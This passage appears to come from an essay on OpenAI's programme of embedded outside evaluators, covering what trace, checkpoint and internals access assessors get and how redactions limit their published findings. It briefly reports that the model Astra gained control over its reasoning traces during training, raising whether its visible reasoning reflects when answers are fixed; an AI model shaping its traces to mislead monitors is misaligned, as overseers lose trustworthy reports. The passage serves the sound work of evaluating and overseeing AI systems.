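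According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will also be able to sample from such checkpoints and design its own experiments. This access is enough to count answers over repeated runs, and to do resampling if the tools accept a partial trace. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its traces grew during reinforcement learning. By forcing answers at successive checkpoints, METR could test whether Astra's answers also settled earlier in the trace as training went on, which users of the released model cannot do.

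Only the fourth assessor, Goodfire, has a task that explicitly involves model internals. Its work on *Reasoning Theater* suggests it has the skills to run probes on a frontier model. But its agreed task is to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree, and object in particular to restrictions on talking to staff and reading internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. To test when an answer is fixed, assessors need permission to cut traces, record activations and publish the counts more than they need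 to talk to staff. The announced terms show that some assessors can read traces and sample from models, but not that any of them can run the full set of checks and publish the results independently.

Redactions could weaken even a well-run test. A probe's AUC means little if the assessor has to withhold the number of questions, the baseline or how the labels were made. Apollo Research and Transluce have secured the right to say how redactions affect their conclusions, and Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Other outside testers should report refused access just as they report failed runs, so readers can tell a check that found nothing from one that nobody could carry out.
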